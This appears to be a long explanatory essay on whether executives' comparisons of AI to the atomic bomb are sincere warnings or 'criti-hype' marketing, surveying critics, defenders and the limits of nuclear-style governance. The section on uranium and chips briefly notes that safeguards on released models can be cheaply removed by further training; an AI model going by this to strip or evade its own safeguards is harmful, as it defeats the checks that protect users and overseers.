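# Is comparing AI to the atomic bomb a sales pitch? The "criti-hype" argument and the replies to it

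## What have AI leaders said about the bomb, and what does "criti-hype" mean?

Technology executives have compared artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons for more than a decade. Elon Musk did so in 2014, before he founded an AI company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has compared his firm to the Manhattan Project, the US government programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used a nuclear comparison in January 2026 to argue against selling advanced computer chips to China. Such comparisons may be about AI itself, its dangers, its development or the means of controlling it.

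Critics answer that this talk works as advertising. They argue that warnings of catastrophe make a company's products look powerful, which helps the company sell products or shares or gain influence, whether or not the speaker intends it. Many of these critics use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's claims of power and turns them into warnings. People who work on AI safety reply that the warnings are sincere and older than the companies, and that the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 supports them.

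Both sides use a few key terms. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general AI models. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Writers who think this risk is a distraction contrast it with present harms, which AI already causes through labour exploitation, surveillance, discrimination, fraud and environmental damage. Some of them also suspect the labs of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain, often by burdening smaller rivals. Writers who believe the labs look for costly signals, which are actions that provide evidence of a belief because someone who didn't hold it would not make the sacrifice involved. One possible example is a withheld release, in which a company delays a model or limits who may use it and gives danger as the reason.

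### Four kinds of bomb comparison

AI leaders have compared AI to the bomb in four ways, referring to the danger, the project, the control of the technology or the inventor's remorse. Saying that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war, for example, has little in common with saying that a company works on the scale of Los Alamos.

Musk compared the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. On 3 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people, to his Twitter followers and described AI as "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes this message and a second one, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a larger one.) Later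 that year he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that its developers were "summoning the demon", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. Musk ran a car maker and a rocket company at the time, and became an AI leader only later, when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

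The most famous comparison of AI with other dangers dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights the signatures of Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. TechSpot reported that Amodei also signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included people from outside the industry, such as philosophers, economists, lawyers and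 pandemic scientists. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion.

The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but it includes no probability and no claim that AI would do as much damage as a nuclear war. The headline of the Center's press release went further, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Schneier (2023), who signed the statement, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI deserves the serious attention people give to pandemics and nuclear war, without panic, and the coverage surprised him. A signature is therefore rather weak evidence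 of what the signatory believes.

Schneier also noted that the *New York Times* headline attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders", while the BBC headline attributed it to "experts". Both descriptions were accurate, but the marketing reading is much more plausible for industry leaders, since experts at universities have no chatbot to sell. On the day the statement was published, the *Los Angeles Times* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

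Altman made the plainest comparison to the Manhattan Project. In 2019 he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that it had been an effort on the scale to which OpenAI aspired, and Metz published the remark in a profile in March 2023. Altman was talking about size and ambition, not danger, and OpenAI had no commercial product on sale at the time. The comparison also has implications for the state's role, because the Manhattan Project was a publicly funded government programme under army command.

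Control comparisons liken the rules AI might need to those for nuclear technology. Eight days before the extinction statement, Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the most powerful AI efforts would probably one day need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For efforts above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This comparison is to an institution, and it depends on whether inspectors could track computing power as they track uranium. The three founders were writing about future systems and did not claim that the ChatGPT of 2023 needed nuclear-style inspection.

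Amodei's remark was also about control, but it was much sharper. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is loose, because chips are a general-purpose ingredient rather than a finished weapon like a warhead. He used it to argue that a government should not let its companies sell a rival state the means to a decisive military advantage.

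Altman also expressed the inventor's remorse in July 2025, as a guest on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Lichtenberg (2025) reported on the interview for Fortune in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*. According to Windows Central, Altman spoke of moments in science when researchers "look at their creation and just say, you know: 'What have we done?'" The quotation doesn't mention the bomb, but eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reports that he was comparing AI development with the Manhattan Project scientists who watched the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in 1945. In the same conversation he previewed GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month. Windows Central reported him as saying that it "feels very fast" and that he was a little nervous.

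| Kind | Who and when | What they said | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Musk, August 2014 | AI is "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Twitter, in Pasick |
| Danger | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and several hundred others, May 2023 | Extinction risk from AI deserves priority beside pandemics and nuclear war | Statement of the Center for AI Safety |
| Project | Altman, 2019 | The Manhattan Project had the scale to which OpenAI aspired | Interview with Metz, *The New York Times* |
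| Control | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | The most powerful AI efforts will probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* |
| Control | Amodei, January 2026 | Selling advanced AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | World Economic Forum, Davos |
| Inventor's remorse | Altman, July 2025 | "What have we done?" | Theo Von's podcast, in Windows Central |

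The marketing reading fits some of these comparisons better than others. A project comparison plainly flatters the company, so an executive has an obvious reason to make it. Remorse implies success, since people don't regret an invention that failed to work. A danger comparison helps sell a product only if the listener infers that something that could be terrible must also be powerful, and that the power is worth paying for. Most people do not make that inference about asbestos, for example. A control comparison would benefit the company, if at all, more through governments than through customers, and the benefit would depend on who ends up bearing the restrictions.

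### Vinsel's complaint about the critics

Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, came out early in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and was not about any of this. It listed AI alongside self-driving cars, genetic engineering, blockchain and the "sharing economy". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the essay's central passages.

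In Vinsel's account, entrepreneurs, publicists and others with something to promote announce that a technology is about to transform society, and they dwell on the benefits. Some critics then accept that the transformation is coming but present it as a threat. Vinsel says these critics take the press releases of start-ups and "cover them with hellscapes". He called the result criti-hype because it "both feeds and feeds on hype". It feeds on hype because the critics get their picture of the technology from the people selling it, and it feeds hype because they pass that picture on, often to readers who would have discounted it in an advertisement.

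Vinsel criticised academics as well as journalists. He traced the habit in universities back to at least the 1990s, when researchers began to win substantial grants to study the social and moral aspects of one "emerging technology" after another. Many of them, though he said not all, repeated and even exaggerated industry's most dramatic promises. On this account, critics have an interest in the hype too, because it is easier to justify a research programme on a technology that will remake civilisation than on one that works moderately well in a few settings. Belshaw, who works in digital education, recognised the pattern from earlier enthusiasm for online courses and digital badges, and added that online algorithms reward whatever is either amazing or terrible.

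Two of Vinsel's examples concerned online advertising. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that companies such as Google and Facebook collect data on behaviour to predict it and, increasingly, to shape it. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, a June 2023 essay, objects that Zuboff often repeats bold marketing claims uncritically. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary, former technology employees describe how their products manipulate users. In an interview that Curmudgucation (2022) discusses, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow similarly complained that the film assumes the industry really did what it claimed to have done.

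In April 2022, on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow looked further at the evidence on whether the industry had done so. Advertisers pay a premium to Google and Facebook because the companies promise that data and machine learning let them steer behaviour. Doctorow found little support for that promise. Procter & Gamble, he wrote, stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. Facebook enrolled 61 million users, without their consent, in an experiment to see whether it could get people to vote. About 280,000 of them, less than half of one per cent, voted when the experimenters had expected them to stay at home. Doctorow granted that the same number of votes in a single state could have decided several recent elections, but he thought the effect was far too small to be called mind control and would probably fade with repetition.

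One company's advertising budget and one experiment show the kind of checking Vinsel found missing, though they do not establish how well targeted advertising works in general. The omission also matters commercially. Doctorow was responding to a speech at Stanford University in which Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow reasoned that if the former president believes Google's software can rewrite people's opinions, Google's sales staff can quote him to advertisers.

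The criti-hype argument still allows that technology companies do harm. In the same post, Doctorow accused them of monopoly, fraud and helping swindlers find victims, none of which requires special power over minds. Vinsel later made a similar point about what academics choose to study. In a 2024 essay, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he faulted progressive researchers who publicly deplore the harms of technology but spend their time on the newest fashionable inventions, which few people use yet and which have hurt nobody so far.

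### How the word moved to the executives

Vinsel's scheme contrasts boosters, who naturally stress a technology's benefits, with critics, who warn about its dangers. It has no place for a seller who issues the warnings himself. Vinsel's example of a booster was Elon Musk, which was reasonable for cars and rockets but already out of date for AI, because by 2021 Musk had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons and demons for more than six years.

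On 2 February 2021, in Pluralistic (2021), Doctorow introduced his readers to Vinsel's word "criti-hype" and applied it first to technologists who repent in public, a figure Maria Farrell had called the "prodigal tech bro". He wrote that when such a man confesses to being an evil genius, the man is mainly claiming to be a genius. Doctorow's next example was AI scientists who announce that they are about to cause mass unemployment. They seem to be admitting a wrong, he argued, but they are promising more than their systems can deliver. The idea that a confession can work as a boast is therefore about as old as the word itself, and it comes more from Doctorow than from Vinsel.

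The public arguments of 2023 gave the idea a much larger audience. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Goudarzi mentions more than 1,000 early signatories, and by the time UMBAU's essay appeared there were over 27,000, including Musk. The essay used "criti-hype" much as Vinsel does, mainly for the press, which had repeated the letter's dramatic claims without examining them. But it also treated the letter itself as an attempt by powerful people in the industry to set the agenda. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as its guest completed the word's shift from critics to people selling AI. The presenter introduced criti-hype as the sort of thing people tell you about AI ruining us all "when they're selling something". Opponents of the frontier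 labs now use the word in this sense against executives who warn about their own products.

The older sense of the term is still used alongside the newer one. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating what it calls "Impossible AI", defines criti-hype as criticism that depends on the hype it attacks, and treats it as an obstacle to good law. Its example is emotion AI, software that is supposed to read feelings from faces or voices. According to the paper, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a concern that assumes the software works. Campaigners then shifted attention to the harm the software does to people when it doesn't work. Vinsel himself continued to criticize commentators. When Tristan Harris, the best-known face of *The Social Dilemma*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, neither of whom ran an AI company, wrote that AI's "godlike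 powers" would master humanity, Vinsel remarked that both men "bloviate free of empirical inquiry", according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

Accusing an executive of hype requires different evidence than accusing a critic. Vinsel accuses critics of negligence for repeating a claim without checking it. An executive is making his own claim, and he has usually seen test results that outsiders have not. If his warning is false, carelessness explains it less well than it would for a journalist, so the accuser needs evidence about the product or about what the executive gains when people believe him. Doctorow also allowed for the possibility that the companies sincerely believe they have powers they do not have.

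Vinsel's demand for evidence also applies to anyone who uses the term "criti-hype", because dismissing a warning as hype is itself a claim about what the technology can do. UMBAU's essay called the pause letter's central claim nonsense and ChatGPT merely a text generator, but it tested its own claims no more than the newspapers had tested the letter's.

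## What exactly is the charge, and who makes it?

The argument that AI warnings are marketing took much of its shape from an earlier dispute about Facebook. In September 2021, seven months after Vinsel's *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the BuzzFeed News reporter Joseph Bernstein published an essay in *Harper's Magazine* on the movement against false information online, which he called "Big Disinformation". According to Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, he argued that the problem attracted far more attention and funding than it merited. The *Columbia Journalism Review* adds that, in his view, the movement wants social media users to see themselves as dupes of sophisticated advertising algorithms. Facebook had good reason to like that picture because, as Bernstein remarked, nothing could appeal more to an advertiser than a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

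Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about the press and technology companies, applied the argument to AI in an April 2023 Techdirt article, concluding that "the paranoia is the marketing". She quoted Bernstein's line about the advertiser and rewrote it for OpenAI, with future employees and investors as the buyers and superintelligence as the product. She made Sam Altman "Exhibit A" of what she called AI panic marketing and collected his warnings, such as his comment that the bad case would be "lights out for all of us".

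### The accusers of 2023

Brian Merchant had made the fullest case about two weeks earlier in *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a column for the Los Angeles Times. He asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said it would one day be quite easy to do great harm with such models. OpenAI had also just released a working paper with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that about 19 per cent of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models.

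Merchant argued that the fear attracts both ordinary users, who want to try a service that people call scary, and companies, which expect an upheaval and don't want to be left behind. On companies, he cited David Noble, a historian of technology, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they were afraid of missing out. But managers who buy for that reason are afraid of their competitors. A forecast about jobs plays on that fear directly, while a warning that AI might kill everyone adds little to it. Merchant's argument therefore applies better to the working paper than to warnings about extinction or comparisons to the bomb.

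On the day of Merchant's column, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter through DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru had founded. They complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" that inflates what automated systems can do. They wrote that people who believe the hype trust the output too much and hold the software responsible for decisions its builders made. But they traced the letter's fears to longtermism, an outlook that gives great weight to the distant future. That accusation is more about bad philosophy than salesmanship.

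Mitchell and Bender made the commercial accusation in separate remarks. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter put forward a narrative that benefits the supporters of the institute, which had the Musk Foundation as a major donor. Bender said on Twitter that hype of this kind helps the people building AI to sell it. The pause letter fits this accusation poorly, though, because it asked the labs to hold back. Merchant also named Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, among researchers who had long said that fear of a murderous computer distracts people from more ordinary damage.

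The extinction statement of May 2023 listed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk to humanity, and Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected replies to it. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and said that nuclear weapons and global warming were the real risks. Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, predicted that the signatories would never sign a similar document about the harm AI companies already do. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch pointed out that the signatories did not call for a pause, which might have threatened OpenAI's lead. The tech writer Robert Bateman recalled that a few weeks earlier Altman had talked about leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data.

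Rofer was unusual in addressing the nuclear comparison itself. Merchant and the DAIR group wrote about the dangers of AI in general, and the 2026 essays by Richard Seymour, Michael Serazio and Philip Ball are about extinction. Weiss-Blatt did attack one nuclear comparison, but it came from the campaigner Tristan Harris, who had no AI model to sell. She objected that he gave no evidence when he told an audience that AI is to everything else "what nukes are to the physical world". These writers' arguments therefore apply mainly to bomb comparisons about danger, and much less to those about control or the scale of a project.

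Bender developed her side of the argument with the sociologist Alex Hanna, first in Scientific American and then in a book, *The AI Con* (2025). In the article, they wrote that language models produce plausible but unreliable text that makes trustworthy sources harder to find. In the book, they discussed boosters and "doomers" (people who expect AI to destroy humanity) in a single chapter and rejected both positions. If the models are as poor as Bender and Hanna think, both camps overrate them in the same way. That argument depends on what the products can do, which may have changed since 2023.

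### The charge returns in 2026

In 2026 the critics turned from OpenAI to Anthropic. That April Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software. The philosopher Shannon Vallor was among those who criticized the industry's warnings in a BBC article that month. In June the technology writer Om Malik objected to the model's name in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). The Greeks distinguished *logos*, reasoned argument that anyone can question, from *mythos*, a story that a community accepts without checking. Malik took the name to mean that Anthropic wanted to be trusted without being checked, and he described the company's manner as "authority posing as confessional cosplay". The name's etymology is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but Malik's preference for safety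 evaluations over stories is reasonable.

Anthropic provided a better example in July because it was an actual advertisement, while critics usually have to argue that an interview or an open letter works like one. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) reported on the commercial, which was about asking the "hard questions" of AI. He thought it hinted that the technology could kill everyone.

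The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discussed AI companies' warnings alongside their fundraising. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help, while Anthropic and OpenAI were raising historic amounts of capital. The fundraising gives the companies a motive to make such forecasts, but it doesn't show that investors paid because of them.

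The largest round of accusations came after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the company, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. The accusations came from the socialist magazine Jacobin, the conservative Daily Wire, a professor of communication and a science writer.

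### Three versions of the charge

These critics agree that the warnings serve the industry, but they disagree about how, and each explanation needs different evidence. Some accuse executives of exaggerating deliberately. Others think the executives are sincere but that their warnings sell the product anyway. A third explanation is that the press and investors favour alarming speakers, so those are the people the public hears.

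**Deliberate exaggeration**

1. AI executives know that the danger is smaller than they say.
2. A product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and customers and investors pay for power.
3. Sellers do not frighten people about their own goods unless it pays.
4. Therefore AI executives exaggerate the danger in order to sell.

Merchant and Weiss-Blatt come closest to this version. Its first premise is the hardest to support because it is about what somebody privately believes. Merchant infers it from conduct, arguing that a person who really feared a technology would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Altman had said that releasing products early would let OpenAI make mistakes and deal with abuses "while the stakes are fairly low". Merchant replied that Altman was asking people to trust a company with revenue targets to meet. Merchant may be right to refuse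 that trust, but a person could sincerely hold Altman's view, so the conduct doesn't show that Altman was pretending.

The AI researcher David Krueger answered the accusation before a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript at openparliament.ca, he calls the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers were worried about extinction decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, though they could still be overstating it. Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

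**Sincere but profitable**

1. The people who issue the warnings believe them.
2. Anyone who accepts that AI could destroy humanity must also accept that it is extraordinarily powerful.
3. Customers and investors pay for power.
4. Therefore the warnings help to sell AI, whatever the speakers intend.

Seymour grants the first premise. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, since people in technology have said such things for years. He then adds a second way in which belief in the danger helps the industry. Careful people tell themselves that if they don't build the technology, reckless people will. In his words, "The risk is the justification." Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his essay, describes the result as an industry that presents AI both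 as a threat to human existence and as something to develop as fast as possible. This part of the argument does not depend on customers, and it explains how a researcher who fears AI can work at a frontier lab with a clear conscience.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, states the commercial part of the charge more directly. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, and he writes that the warnings about AI are part of the sale, "intentional or not". If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it can surely deal with some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors at that price expect the most powerful technology in history.

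Serazio's own research complicates this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In those he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Anthropic's July commercial shows that companies can also use fear, but the emphasis on everyday tasks suggests that their marketers don't see the threat of extinction as an obvious way to win over the public. Television is a poor guide to what persuades investors and corporate buyers, who may respond differently.

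Seymour and Serazio also differ on whether the warnings are true. Serazio says the risks can be real. Seymour thinks the warnings rest on a confusion about what it means for a language model to have a goal. He needs a separate argument about the technology to support this, because a belief can be profitable and still be true. Leigh Phillips answered a day later in the same magazine, Jacobin, with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which he objects to fellow leftists who dismiss the dangers as criti-hype and treat whistleblowers as "tech bros". He accepts that the industry hypes its products but denies that this settles anything about the danger.

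**Selection**

1. People who know about AI disagree widely about its dangers.
2. Reporters and investors give more attention and money to the speakers who make the most dramatic claims.
3. The public and politicians therefore hear mostly from those speakers.
4. Therefore the prominence of the warnings is a poor guide to what informed people think, or to the evidence.

In this version of the charge, nobody has to lie, and the speakers needn't gain anything. An early example is New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which came out soon after the pause letter. It described a competition for attention in which a program that writes useful code is astonishing but makes less of a story than the end of the world. Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but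 the magazine allowed that they "might actually believe it, too". It also cited a study of British news coverage in which more than half the articles about AI concerned new industry products and 12 per cent mentioned Musk. Those figures show that reporters follow the industry closely, but not that they prefer its pessimists.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. He describes an edition of the BBC programme *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also argues that Silicon Valley promoted itself with a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and that it did this so successfully that the men now seem to believe the myth themselves.

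The Daily Wire complained that news outlets had repeated Coxon's predictions without mentioning how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. His warning did spread more widely than earlier ones. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023, including an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. If alarm alone were enough to attract coverage, those episodes should have spread as widely. Fortune said one thing that set Coxon's case apart was Hubinger's public support. Reporters may therefore have covered it partly because a senior colleague backed him, which is a respectable reason to run a story. Still, they have no story to write about an employee who is not worried and stays in the job.

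The versions lead to different expectations about when people issue warnings, what they say in private and which companies do the warning.

| Version | Timing | Private statements | Which firms warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Warnings start once there is something to sell, and cluster around launches and fundraising | Milder than the public warnings, with some talk of fear as a tactic | Firms that gain most from looking powerful; they stop if the warnings start to cost them business |
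| Sincere but profitable | Warnings may begin before there is a product, and continue when they are inconvenient | As worried as the public warnings, or more so | Firms whose founders and staff already feared AI |
| Selection | Individuals warn at a fairly steady rate, while coverage rises and falls with the news | Mixed, with many calm insiders whom reporters seldom quote | People at any firm may warn, but the most alarming speakers get the coverage and the money |

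The claim of deliberate exaggeration is the most vulnerable to evidence of the three. Internal messages in which executives confided to one another the fears they voice in public would badly weaken it, and messages in which they laughed about those fears would come close to proving it. A researcher could test the selection claim by surveying AI staff and comparing their views with those quoted in newspapers.

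The charge is hardest to refute when it accepts that the warnings are sincere but holds that they are profitable anyway, especially in Serazio's wording. Because he writes "intentional or not", evidence of motive, such as a diary or private email, can't count against him. Old warnings fit his view as well as new ones, and so does a resignation meant to damage the company, since he counts Coxon's among the things that help to sell AI.

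This version of the charge is compatible with every motive, so it gives no reason to trust or distrust the speaker. It is also equally compatible with true and false warnings, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to worry. It would even apply to an executive who said the opposite. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* portrays Sundar Pichai of Google as the calm one, who presents AI as a manageable extension of products people already use, which is also a sales pitch. If alarm and reassurance can both sell AI, pointing out that a statement helps sales does not distinguish warnings from reassurance. The premise that talk of catastrophe brings in more money than calm talk would have can still be tested. If warnings turned out to put buyers off, this version would fail too.

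### Accusers with products of their own

Some of the people who accuse AI companies of selling fear run or work for competitors. In April 2026, on the podcast *Core Memory*, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays a Business Insider report, he said it is obviously incredible marketing to announce that you have built a bomb and were about to drop it on someone, and then to offer that person a shelter for $100 million, provided you choose to accept them as a customer. Anthropic had given only 11 organisations access to Mythos, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

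The bomb in Altman's image is real, because nobody needs a shelter from a harmless one. He also conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would have to be released differently. He complained that certain people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. He accused Anthropic more of exploiting a danger than of inventing one, so his remark gives little support to critics who think the models are weak.

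Altman had issued such warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and invoked the Manhattan Project in 2025. His 2026 remarks about Anthropic are close to what Merchant had said about him three years earlier.

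Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, now gains from a calmer public. He told the *Core Memory* podcast that OpenAI would lean towards wider releases, which are easier to defend if people regard a rival's caution as salesmanship. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and said it should talk about personal freedom and the chance to start small businesses. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman thought the benefits justified some harm and that he and Anthropic still disagreed on regulation. Altman also has a personal reason to want less alarm. An arsonist attacked his home shortly before the podcast, and he suggested that catastrophic talk, including the way Anthropic speaks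 about OpenAI, had not helped.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, compared the "doomer" movement to an apocalyptic religion with prophecies about an all-powerful being that doesn't exist. He was accusing doomers of believing something false, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they are only pretending. Weiss-Blatt quoted him with approval in Techdirt, along with Spencer Ante, also of Meta, who said that the leading AI providers already took safety very seriously. She looked for a commercial motive behind Altman's alarm but not behind their statements. Meta had an interest in calm, and OpenAI had an interest in looking powerful. Those interests are reasons to check what LeCun and Altman said, but they don't make either man's claims false.

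## Does the comparison exaggerate what the products can do?

An executive who compares AI to the bomb may exaggerate by choosing a poor analogy or by overrating the product. These faults are separate, because AI could be very dangerous while having little in common with nuclear weapons, and a chatbot could be weak even if the analogy were close in other ways. Critics have found real flaws in the analogy, but several of them make AI look harder to control, not less powerful.

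### Uranium, chips and copies

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce, but a trained AI model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, emphasize this difference in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material to states that want it for energy but not to those that want bombs. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no comparable ingredient.

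The usual reply is that advanced chips are such an ingredient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares them with uranium. Both need heavy investment, both lead to products with safe and harmful uses, and both have a measurable quality, such as enrichment level or operations per watt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium, which would mean knowing where they are and keeping them from rogue actors. Chips may even be easier to police than uranium. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of the goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

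Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate the supply of chips, but they expect this to be temporary. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, say the one important similarity between the two technologies is that both need scarce physical inputs, but that this need stops mattering once a model is released. Many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

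Control over chips can therefore limit who builds the most capable models, probably for some years, but it can do little to limit who uses slightly older ones. That weakens control comparisons. The inspectorate that Altman and his co-founders proposed in 2023 could count data centres but not recall a model that somebody had already published. The same problem somewhat strengthens danger comparisons, because a weapon that anyone could copy for free would be worse than one that needed uranium.

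The same is true of another difference that Klyman and Piliero describe. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two steps. AI has no similar step that separates peaceful from dangerous uses, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist. But their list of things that are true only of AI does include the fact that it "has not yet caused mass deaths", which counts against the danger comparison.

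A more general defence of the analogy is that it need not be close to be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that the lessons often come from the differences. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. One researcher thinks this was because the plan looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. He concludes that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead, a lesson that holds even though chips are very different from warheads.

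Hatz's defence works for scholars who specify which part of nuclear history they are using. It is weaker for an executive who mentions the Manhattan Project in passing without saying whether he means its size, its secrecy or its victims.

### How quickly the harm arrives

The economist Amar Bhidé expects AI to behave like most other technologies, not like a bomb, whose damage is mostly immediate and unmistakable. In *The boring truth about AI*, Bhidé (2024) argues that inventions from steam engines to mRNA vaccines improved gradually, as large numbers of people solved unforeseen problems one by one. This gave courts, police forces and legislatures time to adapt. In his view, the Manhattan Project was an exception, with a military mandate and an enemy to beat. AI has progressed haltingly for more than seven decades. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 40 years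 after an IBM researcher wrote his first chess program.

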